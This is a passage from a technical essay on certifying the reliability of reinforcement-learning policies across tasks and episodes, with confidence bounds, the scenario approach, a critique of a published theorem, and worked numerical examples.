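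These minimums assume that every episode succeeds. With one failure in a task, certification at $B=0.9$ takes 120 episodes instead of 94. The number of episodes needed rises steeply as the true success rate gets closer to $B$, because the lower bound has to fall between them. In a test of 1,000 episodes, a task needs at least 936 successes to be certified at 90%. A task with a true success rate of 95% reaches that number about 98% of the time, so about two such tasks in 100 will count against the policy although they meet the requirement. A task with a true success rate of exactly 90% also meets the requirement, but it will almost never be certified, however many episodes the tester runs.

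In the opening example, policy B's good tasks need only 45 episodes each at $B=0.8$, because they never produce a failure. Policy A has the higher safety level at this threshold, but showing this takes about eleven times as many episodes, since it needs roughly 500 per task for about 99% of its tasks to pass.

With graded scores, the number of episodes needed depends mainly on how much the scores vary and on their possible range. For total rewards between 0 and 1,000 and $\beta=0.0001$, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone lowers the bound by 233 points after 100 episodes, but by only 23 points after 1,000.

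### Allowing for some false bounds

The plain certificate stops working when $n\beta$ reaches $\delta$. A tester with thousands of tasks would have to make $\beta$ very small, although one false bound among thousands would do little harm. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore proved a theorem, numbered 5.1 in their paper, that does not require all the per-task bounds to be true. With $k$ again the number of lower bounds below $B$, their $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

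$$\sum_{i=K}^{n-k}\binom{n-k}{i}(1-\beta)^{i}\beta^{\,n-k-i}-\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{n+1}\Big)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-K}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}.$$

The proof sets aside the $k$ tasks whose bounds are below $B$ and retains the other $n-k$. The first sum is meant to be the probability that at least $K$ of the retained bounds are true. Subtracting $1-\delta/(n+1)$ from it leaves the error probability available for the draw of the tasks, which was $\delta-n\beta$ in the plain certificate. The sum on the right runs up to $n-K$ because that many sampled tasks might fall short of $B$. These are the $k$ tasks set aside and up to $n-k-K$ retained tasks whose bounds might be false.

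The tester can choose $K$ after seeing the data. A large $K$ assumes that few bounds are false, which lowers the right-hand count but leaves less error probability available. Schnitzer and colleagues try every value of $K$ from 0 to $n$ and report the smallest $\varepsilon$. To account for this search, they divide $\delta$ equally among the $n+1$ values.

Dividing the error probability among the values of $K$ lowers the certified safety level considerably. With the plain example's inputs ($n=100$, $k=0$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.00005$), each value of $K$ gets an error probability of only about 0.0001. $K=100$ has no solution, because all 100 bounds are true with a probability of only 99.5% and the equation requires more than 99.99%. Solving the equation for $K=99$ gives $\varepsilon\approx0.113$, and $K=98$ gives 0.131. The best certified safety level is therefore 88.7%, compared with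 94.8% from the plain certificate on the same data. The paper does not work through this example, but readers can check the figures by putting the inputs into its printed equation.

A smaller $\beta$ helps a little. At $\beta=0.0000005$, $K=100$ becomes possible and $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.094, but certifying a task with a perfect record at 90% then takes 138 episodes instead of 94. Even if the tester knew every task's performance exactly, the theorem would require 186 good tasks to certify 94.8%, while the plain certificate requires 100.

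Testers can allow for false bounds without paying for a search. They decide before the test how many false bounds to allow for, say $j$. If at most $j$ of the $n$ bounds are false, at most $k+j$ sampled tasks fall short of $B$, so

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+j}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=\delta-\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\beta)>j\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\beta)$ is the number of false bounds if each is false with probability $\beta$. With $j=0$ this is almost exactly the plain certificate. With $j=1$, a tester of 100 tasks can use $\beta=0.001$, and a perfect record then needs only 66 episodes per task for $B=0.9$. If every bound reaches $B$, the certified safety level is 92.9%. The total falls from 9,400 episodes to 6,600, at a cost of about two percentage points. Unlike the plain certificate, this version requires the episodes in different tasks to be independent of one another,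 which separate test runs should normally satisfy.

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of about $\delta/n$. Their appendix also gives a condition for checking whether a value of $K$ can work, but it compares the first sum with $1-\delta$, while the theorem compares it with $1-\delta/(n+1)$. For 200 tasks with $k=0$, $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$, the value $K=199$ satisfies the appendix's condition, but the theorem's equation has no solution for these values, so a tester should use the equation instead.

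### The scenario approach

The theorem comes from the scenario approach, which engineers use to make decisions under uncertainty. They may want a decision that satisfies a constraint with high probability, such as a bridge design that withstands 99.9% of storms, when they don't know the distribution of storms. As *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020) explains, Calafiore and Campi proposed in 2006 to draw $N$ random cases and find the best decision that satisfies the constraint in all of them. With enough cases, that decision will also satisfy the constraint with the required probability, at a chosen confidence level.

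A decision with more adjustable quantities generally requires more cases. For 15 quantities, a tolerated risk of 0.1% and a confidence of 99.999%, the same paper gives a figure of more than 200,000 cases. A performance certificate has only one adjustable quantity, the threshold, so 11,508 tasks would be enough for the same risk and confidence if the tester knew each task's performance exactly.

For a policy, the cases are tasks, and each task requires the threshold to be no higher than its $J$. The highest threshold that satisfies all the sampled tasks is the lowest $J$ among them. One task with a very low $J$ can make this threshold too low to be useful, so the approach also lets the tester discard some cases. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) describes how to discard them after seeing the sample, in exchange for drawing more cases. The classical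 theorem requires the final decision to violate every discarded constraint, as stated in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019). Discarding the $k$ tasks with the lowest $J$ satisfies this condition if there are no ties, because the new threshold is then higher than the $J$ of each discarded task.

Calafiore uses conformal prediction to explain why discarding works. A new task can fall short of the threshold only if, once it joins the sample, it is one of the $k$ discarded tasks or the one that sets the threshold. By the rank rule from the previous section, with task performance in place of episode scores, this happens with probability $(k+1)/(n+1)$ on average. For continuous distributions, Calafiore also gives the exact probability that the risk exceeds $\varepsilon$, which is the same binomial sum as in the plain certificate, where $B$ is fixed and $k$ is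 random. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) gives a tighter bound than the classical one for general problems, but it cannot improve on the binomial sum for a single threshold, because that sum is already exact.

All of this requires the tester to know the performance in each sampled task. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) used the scenario approach to certify policies on new environments, but required full knowledge of the sampled ones. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) removed this requirement by showing that lower bounds can replace the true performances if the tester allows for some of the bounds being false. It also searched for the best $K$, but did not have to divide the error probability among the values of $K$.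 Its tester decides in advance how many tasks to discard, so the best $K$ does not depend on the data. In the newer theorem, $k$ is the number of lower bounds that fall below $B$, and the best $K$ varies with $k$.

### A gap in the proof

The proof of Theorem 5.1 treats each retained bound as true with probability at least $1-\beta$. This is correct for a task chosen without looking at its episodes, but the proof retains tasks because their bounds, computed from those same episodes, are high. False bounds can be much more common among these tasks. For example, if the success rate is slightly below $B$ in every task, a lower bound can reach $B$ only if it is false. Every retained bound is then false, no matter how small $\beta$ is.

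The plain certificate avoids this problem because it counts false bounds among all $n$ tasks, and the episodes do not affect which tasks are included.

The theorem could still hold despite this gap. A union bound over all $n$ tasks proves it whenever $\beta$ is at most $\delta/(n+1)$, because the chance of any false bound is then at most $n\delta/(n+1)$, which leaves $\delta/(n+1)$ for the draw of the tasks. For the settings in the paper's experiments, a similar argument shows that the chance of a false certificate is at most about 0.5%, within the stated limit of 1%.

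However, the theorem is stated for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and it can fail when $\beta$ is large. For example, suppose that $n=100$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.005$, that every task's success rate is just below $B$, and that each bound wrongly reaches $B$ with the full permitted probability of 0.5%. The true safety level is then zero, but in about 9% of tests at least two bounds reach $B$, and the equation with $K=1$ certifies a level above zero. The certified level is tiny (less than one in a million when exactly two bounds reach $B$), but this error occurs nine times as often as the stated confidence allows. A tester who follows the advice to set $\beta$ near $\delta/n$, which is 0.0001 here, avoids this case.

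The gap is also unlikely to matter for the certificates people want most, those with a high safety level. A false bound can mislead the tester only in a task where true performance is below $B$, and there are few such tasks at that level.

### Experiments with simulated tasks

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their certificates in four simulated environments. In BridgeWorld, an agent crosses a grid by one of two slippery bridges. The slip probability varies between tasks, from 20% to 30% on the left bridge and from 0% to 20% on the right. One policy always takes the left bridge and the other always the right. Cheetah and Walker are the simulated running and walking robots mentioned earlier. Their tasks differ in the robot's mass and size, each scaled by a factor between about 0.37 and 2.7. In Zones, a robot has to visit coloured areas in a given order while avoiding others, and each task is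 a different set of instructions.

In BridgeWorld they used 200 tasks with 1,000 episodes each. In the other environments they compared tests of 50 tasks with 100 episodes each, 100 tasks with 300, and 200 tasks with 1,000. They set $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.01$ and repeated every test with 10 random seeds. For comparison, they estimated the true safety levels from 10 million episodes per environment.

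The certified safety levels were below these estimates in every environment, as they should be. This is weak evidence for the 99% confidence level, since a method whose certificates were false 10% of the time would still have a 35% chance of producing ten correct ones in a row. The justification for the confidence level is therefore mathematical, and the experiments are more useful for estimating how much the certificates understate the true safety level.

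Schnitzer and colleagues report that the certified curves follow the estimated ones closely, especially at high safety levels. In BridgeWorld the certificates also correctly ranked the right-bridge policy as safer. But the sample sizes limit what can be certified, however good the policy is. The table shows the highest success rate that a perfect record can certify in one task, and the highest safety level that each certificate can give if every lower bound reaches $B$. The plain certificate allows for one false bound with 100 or 200 tasks and for none with 50.

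| Tasks × episodes per task | Highest certifiable success rate | Highest safety level, Theorem 5.1 | Highest safety level, plain certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 100 | 91% | 80% | 90% |
| 100 × 300 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| 200 × 1,000 | 99% | 93% | 97% |

A flawless policy tested on 50 tasks would have a certified safety level 20 percentage points below its true level, according to the equation as printed. Calling the certificates tight at high safety levels is much more accurate for the largest test than for the smallest. The largest test takes 200,000 episodes, which is easy in a fast simulator but would be a huge undertaking for a physical robot.

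In further experiments that varied the settings, a $\beta$ near $\delta/n$ gave certificates close to the best across environments. For the graded scores in Cheetah and Walker, the empirical Bernstein bound was usually the tightest with many episodes per task. With few episodes, a bound derived from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band was often the best, which is consistent with the 233 points that the empirical Bernstein bound loses at 100 episodes. Computing a certificate took less than 0.02 seconds on average, so nearly all the time is spent running the policy.

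### Bounds from a learned model of each task

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker computed the per-task lower bound from a learned model of each task instead of averaging episode scores. They used the episodes to learn an interval model, which is a Markov decision process in which every unknown transition probability has a range rather than a single value. For example, if the agent moved left in some state 500 times and slipped in 50 of them, the model would give that slip an interval around 10%. An algorithm then finds the policy's performance under the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. If every interval contains the true probability, the result is a valid lower bound on $J$.

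The tester has to divide the error probability $\beta$ among all the unknown transitions in the model. The largest model in the drone example has 4,096 states and 86,912 transitions. Without further knowledge of the task, the tester can allow each interval an error probability of only about one in a billion, which makes the intervals roughly 1.6 times as wide as for a single transition. Rarely visited states are a bigger problem, because their intervals stay very wide. The calculation also assumes that all the intervals err in the unfavourable direction at once. Testers who know that several transitions share the same probability can reduce these losses by pooling the data for those transitions.

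Schnitzer, Abate and Parker tested this method on six problems, with 300 test tasks in most of them and up to a million episodes per task. For the drone, the lowest success rate in any test task was 71.1%. The method certified with 99% confidence that at most 2.7% of new tasks would have a success rate below 71.0%. In 1,000 fresh tasks, 0.3% fell below that threshold. Discarding the ten worst test tasks allowed a higher threshold but raised the limit on the share of tasks below it to 7.5%. The observed share was 5.7%.

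The learned model may have added little precision here. With a million episodes and $\beta=0.0001$, a Clopper–Pearson bound, which needs no model, would typically be about 70.9% for a task with a 71.1% success rate. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that direct bounds are also more widely applicable, because interval models need a finite set of states with a known structure and become looser as they grow. A direct bound depends only on the episode scores, so it works equally well for a robot with continuous movements and camera images.

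Interval models have one advantage over direct bounds for comparing several policies. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, they give valid lower bounds for every policy, including ones that never ran in the test. A direct bound covers only the policy that produced the episodes, so each new policy needs its own test runs.

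## What each guarantee implies about the other

Suppose a tester runs policies A and B once each in a thousand fresh tasks. Policy A has a 90% chance of success in every task. Each task has a 90% chance of being one in which policy B always succeeds, and B always fails in the others. Each policy's record is then a thousand independent results with a 90% chance of success, so no analysis of the records can tell the policies apart, although $S(0.95)$ is 0 for A and 0.9 for B.

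Drawing more tasks does not help. Any method that certifies $S(0.95)$ with 95% confidence must return 0 in at least 95% of tests of policy A, because any higher figure would be false. Policy B produces the same data, so the method also returns 0 in at least 95% of tests of B, even though B's true level is 90%. With pass-or-fail scores, one episode per task is enough to estimate the average success rate $\mathbb{E}[p]$ but not how success rates vary between tasks.

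### What a few episodes per task reveal

Running a second episode in each task distinguishes the two policies. The probability that both episodes succeed is $0.9^2=0.81$ under policy A and 0.90 under policy B. Policy A produces one success and one failure in 18% of tasks. Policy B never does, so a single such result rules it out. A tester who runs policy A twice in each of 16 tasks has a 96% chance of seeing at least one.

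The probability that both episodes succeed is $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$, the second moment of the distribution of success rates. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance, $\mathbb{E}[p^2]-\mathbb{E}[p]^2$, which is 0 for A and 0.09 for B. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, used this idea to test whether some dog litters have a higher chance of male puppies than others. Here a litter corresponds to a task and a puppy to an episode. From Norwegian records of about 8,000 litters, they estimated a mean of 0.497 and a second moment of 0.249. With a dataset of that size, they could not distinguish this result from a chance of one half in every litter.

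Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of $(2p-1)^2$, which equals $4\mathbb{E}[p^2]-4\mathbb{E}[p]+1$ and so also depends only on these two moments. With a single run per task, the observed success rate is always 0 or 1, so every policy gets a perfect score. With two runs per task, policy A would still score 0.82 on average instead of its true 0.64, because noise in the observed rates raises the score.

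The pattern continues with more episodes. If a tester runs $m$ episodes per task, the probability of exactly $s$ successes in a random task is

$$\binom{m}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^{s}(1-p)^{m-s}\big].$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only the moments $\mathbb{E}[p],\dots,\mathbb{E}[p^m]$, so two policies that agree on these $m$ moments produce identically distributed data, even if they differ otherwise. The tester can also estimate each of these moments without bias. To estimate the $k$-th moment, Tian and colleagues compute, for each task, the share of groups of $k$ episodes in which every episode succeeded, $\binom{s}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$, and average it over tasks. A task with three successes in five episodes contributes 0.3 to the estimate of the second moment, because both episodes succeeded in three of its ten pairs. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36, and this method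 overestimates the second moment on average.

Two policies can have the same mean and second moment of success rates across tasks but different safety levels. Policy C has a success rate of 100% in half of all tasks and 80% in the other half. Policy D has a success rate of 95% in four fifths of tasks and 70% in the rest. Both have a mean of 0.9 and a second moment of 0.82, so two episodes per task cannot distinguish them. At a threshold of 80%, C's safety level is 100% and D's is 80%. At a threshold of 95%, C's safety level is 50% and D's is still 80%.

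A third episode makes it possible to distinguish C from D, but the difference is small, since all three episodes succeed with probability 75.6% under C and 75.45% under D. Even with the best test for these two policies, a tester would need roughly 10,000 tasks with three episodes each to keep both kinds of error at 5%. Estimating the moments that $m$ episodes identify in principle can therefore require far more tasks than is realistic.

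If there are only a few types of task, a few episodes per task can identify the whole distribution. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) proves that $2r-1$ episodes per task are enough for $r$ types, whatever the distribution of scores within each type. Policies C and D each have two types of task, which is why three episodes can separate them and two cannot. Detailed scores can reduce the number of episodes needed. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that $(2r-1)/(k-1)$ episodes per task, rounded up, are enough if every set of $k$ types has linearly independent score distributions, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. With five types, pass-or-fail scores require nine episodes per task, while graded scores with five linearly independent distributions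 require three. Recording only success or failure may therefore discard the information that separates the types. These results help only if the tester knows that there are few types, which the data alone cannot establish.

### Estimating the distribution of success rates

Milletarì and Kundu evaluate the distribution of success rates. The problem of estimating such a distribution from a few trials for each rate goes back at least to the 1960s, when Frederic Lord studied it for psychological tests, where each person has an unknown probability of answering correctly and answers only a few questions.

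The usual measure of error here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average shift in success rates that turns one distribution into the other. It equals the area between the two curves of $S(B)$ against $B$. For policies C and D it is 0.09, so after a test with two episodes per task, every estimate is at least half of that, 0.045, away from one of the two. More generally, Tian and colleagues prove that with $m$ episodes per task, every estimation method has an expected error above $1/(4m)$ for some distribution, no matter how many tasks the tester draws. For ten episodes per task, this bound is 0.025.

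Treating each task's observed success rate as its true rate gives an error that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of episodes per task, even with unlimited tasks. Tian and colleagues instead look for a distribution whose moments match the estimated ones. Their proof uses the fact that the average of any polynomial of degree $m$ depends only on the first $m$ moments, and that such polynomials can approximate any function with a slope of at most 1 to within a constant multiple of $1/m$. Two distributions with the same first $m$ moments are therefore within a constant multiple of $1/m$ of each other.

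High moments are hard to estimate, so this method fails when $m$ is large compared with the logarithm of the number of tasks, $N$. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. The estimate's error is of order $1/m$ while $m$ is at most of order $\log N$, and of order $1/\sqrt{m\log N}$ for a range of larger $m$. Both rates are the best possible up to constant factors.

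These methods can work well in practice. Tian and colleagues estimated how the probability of leaving at least 15 minutes late varies across 25,156 flights, each with at least 50 records. Using only six or ten records per flight, they obtained a distribution very close to the one from the full records.

However, a good estimate does not by itself provide a certificate. For ten episodes per task at 95% confidence, the error bound of Tian and colleagues has one term of 0.31 and another that falls below 0.1 only after about 600 trillion tasks. A small earth mover's distance also does little to constrain the safety level at a particular threshold. If every task's success rate falls from 90.1% to 89.9%, the distance is only 0.002, but $S(0.9)$ drops from 1 to 0. To avoid overstating $S(B)$, a tester whose estimate is within a distance $w$ of the truth must read the estimated curve at a higher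 threshold, $B+h$, and then subtract $w/h$. With $w=0.01$ and $h=0.05$, the tester subtracts 20 percentage points.

Tests often have different numbers of episodes in different tasks. *Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters with Trial Heterogeneity* (Lee, Baćak and Kennedy, 2025) studies this case using conviction rates in Pennsylvania, where counties differ greatly in the number of court cases. Its error bounds depend on the harmonic mean of the numbers of trials, which small numbers pull down sharply. If half the tasks have 100 episodes and half have 5, the harmonic mean is 9.5, while the ordinary average is 52.5. A handful of tasks with few episodes adds little error, but a large share of them can dominate the error. The method is precise because it assumes that the distribution of success rates has a smooth density. A policy like B, whose success rate is 0% or 100% on every task, violates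 this assumption.

### Converting one guarantee into the other

Although neither guarantee determines the other, each limits how bad the other can be. Suppose first that at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of tasks have a success rate of at least $B$. An episode in one of those tasks succeeds with probability at least $B$, and in the worst case an episode in any other task always fails. Hence

$$S(B)\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr(\text{next episode succeeds})\ \ge\ B(1-\varepsilon).$$

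If at least 95% of tasks have a success rate of at least 80%, for example, the next episode in a new task succeeds with probability at least 76%. The bound is exact if every task that meets the threshold $B$ has a success rate of exactly $B$ and all other tasks always fail. Policy B satisfies this condition at a threshold of 100%, and policy A satisfies it at 90%, where all its tasks meet the threshold.

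For the other direction, suppose that episodes in new tasks fail with probability at most $\eta$. Every task with a success rate below $B$ has a failure rate above $1-B$. If such tasks made up more than $\eta/(1-B)$ of the distribution, they alone would push the overall failure rate above $\eta$. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{next episode fails})\le\eta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad S(B)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\eta}{1-B}.$$

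This is Markov's inequality for failure rates. It gives the following minimum safety levels.

| Failure rate of episodes | $B=80\%$ | $B=90\%$ | $B=95\%$ | $B=99\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

If the episodic failure rate is 1%, the bound for $B=90\%$ is tight when a tenth of tasks have a success rate just below 90% and the others never fail. At $B=99\%$ the bound is zero, because every task could have a success rate just below 99% while the average is arbitrarily close to 99%. The conversion is therefore useful only when the episodic failure rate is much smaller than the failure rate the customer would accept in a single task.

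Both conversions keep the confidence level, because they follow from the certified statement by arithmetic. A tester with 299 successes in 299 tasks can claim with 95% confidence that $\eta$ is at most 1%, and so that all the safety levels in that row hold at once.

For policies that almost never fail, this conversion takes far fewer episodes than the plain certificate. The plain certificate needed about 608,000 episodes, spread over 528 tasks, to claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of tasks have a success rate of at least 99%. The same claim follows from an episodic failure rate of at most 0.01%, which takes 46,050 tasks with one successful episode each. This is a thirteenth of the episodes but 87 times as many tasks, so it suits a tester whose simulator can generate tasks easily. The conversion gives a weak guarantee when a policy fails occasionally on every task. If every task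 has a success rate of 95%, it can never certify a safety level above 50% at $B=90\%$, although the true level is 100%.

Knowing the variance $V$ of the success rates can improve the bound. If $\mu$ is the mean and $B$ is below it, Cantelli's inequality gives

$$S(B)\ \ge\ \frac{(\mu-B)^2}{V+(\mu-B)^2}.$$

For policies C and D, with $\mu=0.9$ and $V=0.01$, this bound guarantees that at least 80% of tasks have a success rate of at least 70%, while the mean alone guarantees 67%. For policy A, with $V=0$, the bound gives 100% at every threshold below 90%. In practice, a certificate would also need confidence bounds on $\mu$ and $V$, and estimating $V$ takes at least two episodes per task.

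Conformal prediction can use the second moment in a similar way. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, show that independent repeated measurements allow a guarantee of "second-moment coverage", which controls conditional error rates better than the usual marginal guarantee does. In their simulations, these error rates were uniformly small. The stronger guarantee made the prediction sets much wider when the underlying model was poorly calibrated, but only slightly wider when it was accurate.

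The conversions are weaker for graded scores. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1,000. A task with an average score of 600 may have only slightly more than 20% of its episodes reach 500, if those episodes score 1,000 and the rest score just below 500. In the other direction, if 99% of episodes in new tasks score at least 600, then at least 90% of tasks reach 600 in at least 90% of their episodes. Since no score is negative, those tasks average at least 540.

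### Several future episodes in one new task

Many users will run a policy more than once in their task but not indefinitely. If they run it $k$ times, the probability that every episode succeeds is

$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ succeed})=\mathbb{E}[p^k].$$

Benchmarks for AI agents already report the probability that a policy succeeds in all $k$ episodes of a randomly drawn task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports it and credits the earlier benchmark τ-bench. At $k=1$, it is the chance of success in the next episode. As $k$ grows, tasks with any chance of failure contribute less, and the probability approaches the share of tasks in which the policy never fails.

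Users may have other requirements for the $k$ episodes, and these can reverse the ranking of policies A and B:

| Result in one new task | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Next episode succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| All of the next 10 succeed | 35% | 90% |
| At least 8 of the next 10 succeed | 93% | 90% |
| At least one of the next 3 succeeds | 99.9% | 90% |
| At least 80 of the next 100 succeed | 99.9% | 90% |
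| At least 95 of the next 100 succeed | 6% | 90% |

Policy A is better for a user who can retry or who can tolerate a fifth of episodes failing. Policy B is better for a user who needs a long run without failures and can accept a 10% chance that the policy will never work in their task.

Among all policies with an average success rate of 90%, A and B are the extremes in the chance of an unbroken run of successes. $\mathbb{E}[p^k]$ always lies between $\mathbb{E}[p]^k$ and $\mathbb{E}[p]$, so the chance of ten successes in a row must be between 35% and 90%. Testing one episode per task can't narrow this range. Two episodes per task narrow it but don't determine the exact chance. For example, policies C and D give the same data in a two-episode test, but C has a 55% chance of ten successes in a row and D has 48%.

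The average score over $k$ episodes approaches task performance as $k$ grows. The probability that this average is at least $B$ therefore approaches $S(B)$, unless some tasks have a performance of exactly $B$. Policy A is an exception at $B=90\%$. Its safety level is 100%, but its chance of at least 90 successes in 100 episodes is 58%, and falls towards 50% as the number of episodes increases.

Even when a task-level guarantee holds, a user may see a lower success rate over a limited number of episodes than the guarantee specifies. Suppose the certificate promises that at least 95% of tasks have a success rate of at least 80%. A new user who runs 100 episodes is guaranteed only a 53% chance of seeing 80 or more successes, because a task with a success rate of exactly 80% reaches that number little more than half the time. For 70 or more successes, the chance is at least 94%. A user who knows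 how many episodes they will run could instead ask for a certificate on the number of successes in those episodes. The tester would run that many episodes in each fresh task, count each batch as one success if it reached the required number and one failure otherwise, and apply the episodic methods.

### Task-level certificates from batches

Batches also lead to better task-level certificates. Suppose the tester runs $m$ episodes in each task and passes the task only if all of them succeed. A task with a success rate below $B$ passes with probability less than $B^m$. If such tasks make up more than $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, a random task passes with probability at most $1-\varepsilon(1-B^m)$. The tester can therefore certify $S(B)\ge1-\varepsilon$ if every task in the sample passes and the number of tasks $n$ satisfies

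$$\big(1-\varepsilon(1-B^m)\big)^n\le\delta .$$

With $m=1$, this is the conversion from an episodic guarantee. Larger values of $m$ require fewer tasks but more episodes in total. To claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of tasks have a success rate of at least 99%, a tester must run the following numbers of tasks and episodes without a failure.

| Episodes per task | Tasks | Total episodes |
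|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46,050 | 46,050 |
| 10 | 4,814 | 48,140 |
| 100 | 725 | 72,500 |
| 200 | 530 | 106,000 |

The last row uses almost the same number of tasks as the plain certificate but about a sixth of its episodes.

The argument extends to policies that sometimes fail. The tester computes a lower bound for each task, as before, and counts the $k$ tasks whose bounds are below $B$. In a task whose performance really is below $B$, the lower bound is also below $B$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. The count therefore detects each bad task with at least that probability. If the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound of $u$ on the share of tasks that fail the check, using all of $\delta$, the share of tasks with performance below $B$ is at most

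$$\varepsilon=\frac{u}{1-\beta}.$$

Unlike in the plain certificate, $\beta$ can be as large as 10%, because allowing for missed bad tasks only slightly raises the bound on the fraction of bad tasks. With 100 tasks, 99% confidence and $B=90\%$, 22 successes in 22 episodes per task certify a safety level of 95.0%, whereas the plain certificate needed 94 episodes per task to certify 94.8%. Tasks with some failures also pass more easily. In a test of 1,000 episodes, a task needs 913 successes instead of 936.

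This certificate requires the test runs in different tasks to be independent, but it holds for every $\beta$ below 1. It also avoids the gap in the proof of Theorem 5.1, because it does not require the bounds that reach $B$ to be true with probability $1-\beta$.

### Worst tasks and worst episodes

The choice between tasks and episodes also arises when researchers define safety for training. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents learning algorithms that train on an available set of tasks and give probabilistic guarantees of safety on new tasks from the same distribution. It considers several definitions of safety, one of which is a high enough average performance over all tasks. More cautious definitions use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level $\alpha$ is the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of a distribution.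 CVaR can be applied to task performance, which gives the average over the worst tasks, or to individual scores, which gives the average over the worst episodes.

At a level of 10%, the two versions differ greatly for policy A. The worst 10% of its tasks have an average success rate of 90%, like all its tasks, but the worst 10% of its episodes are all failures, so their average is 0. For policy B, both averages are 0 because all its failures occur in the worst tasks.

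The average over the worst episodes can never be higher than the average over the worst tasks. The episodes from the worst 10% of tasks are themselves a tenth of all episodes, so the worst tenth of episodes must score at least as badly. It follows that a guarantee about the worst episodes also covers the worst tasks:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\ge c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(J)\ge c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad S(c)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

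The last step holds because, if more than a share $\alpha$ of tasks had performance below $c$, the worst tasks would average less than $c$. For pass-or-fail scores with a failure rate of $\eta$, the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes averages $1-\eta/\alpha$, which gives the same result as the earlier Markov conversion. For graded scores the result can be much stronger, because it uses the size of the low scores as well as their frequency. If the worst 10% of episodes average 450 points, at least 90% of tasks have an average of at least 450. A tester can certify this from one episode per task, using Vincent and colleagues' band for the whole distribution of scores.

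The two averages are close when scores vary much less within tasks than between them, because the worst episodes then come mostly from the worst tasks.

Schnitzer and colleagues object that the analysis by Kostas and colleagues assumes the tester knows each task's performance exactly. This assumption would matter most for a definition based on the worst tasks. Single scores from fresh tasks are enough to estimate both the overall average and the average over the worst episodes. The worst tasks are harder to identify, since a task may look bad only because its few test episodes went badly. As a result, the CVaR computed from the tasks' observed averages is too low on average. This estimate is conservative, but it can make a policy like A look much worse than it is.

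## Using several episodes from the same task

Once a tester has set up a task, running another episode in it often takes little extra work. Task-level certificates require repeated episodes anyway, so testers will also want to use the repeats to support a claim about the next episode in a new task. Treating all the episodes as one large sample can produce false certificates far more often than the stated confidence allows.

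### Dependence within a task

Suppose a tester knows that a task has a success rate of 80%. The first episode then gives no information about the second, which succeeds with probability 80% either way. In this sense, episodes from one task are independent once the task is fixed. In practice the tester doesn't know the success rate, so an early failure is evidence that the task is hard, and with policy B it is conclusive evidence.

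For the scores $G_1$ and $G_2$ of two episodes in the same randomly drawn task,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(G_1,G_2)=\mathrm{Var}(J).$$

The noise within the task contributes nothing to the covariance, since it is independent between episodes. All of it comes from the task performance $J$ that the two episodes share. Dividing by the variance of a single score gives the within-task correlation,

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},$$

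which is the share of the variance of episode scores that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for policy A, 1 for policy B and 0.11 for policies C and D.

When each episode either succeeds or fails, $\rho$ also describes how much one failure raises the chance of another. If a share $\eta$ of all episodes fail, the next episode in the same task after a failure fails with probability $\eta+\rho(1-\eta)$. Under policy C or D, one failure raises the next episode's chance of failure from 10% to 20%.

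### The pooling error

Suppose a policy always fails in 2% of tasks and always succeeds in the rest, so its true success rate in new tasks is 98%. A tester draws 50 tasks and runs 20 episodes in each. With probability $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, the sample contains no task in which the policy fails, and all 1,000 episodes succeed. If the tester treats these as 1,000 independent trials, the Clopper–Pearson formula then gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 99.7%, which is above the true rate. The tester will therefore get a false bound in 36% of tests, although 95% confidence allows at most 5%.

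More episodes per task make the claim worse. With 1,000 episodes in each of the 50 tasks, the chance of missing the bad tasks is still 36%, but the pooled bound rises to 99.994%.

A valid analysis treats each task as one trial, which gives 50 successes in 50 trials. If the true success rate is $\mu$, the chance that a task produces only successes is at most $\mu$, so the chance that all 50 tasks do is at most $\mu^{50}$. The resulting Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 94.2%, and it is valid for every policy and any number of episodes per task.

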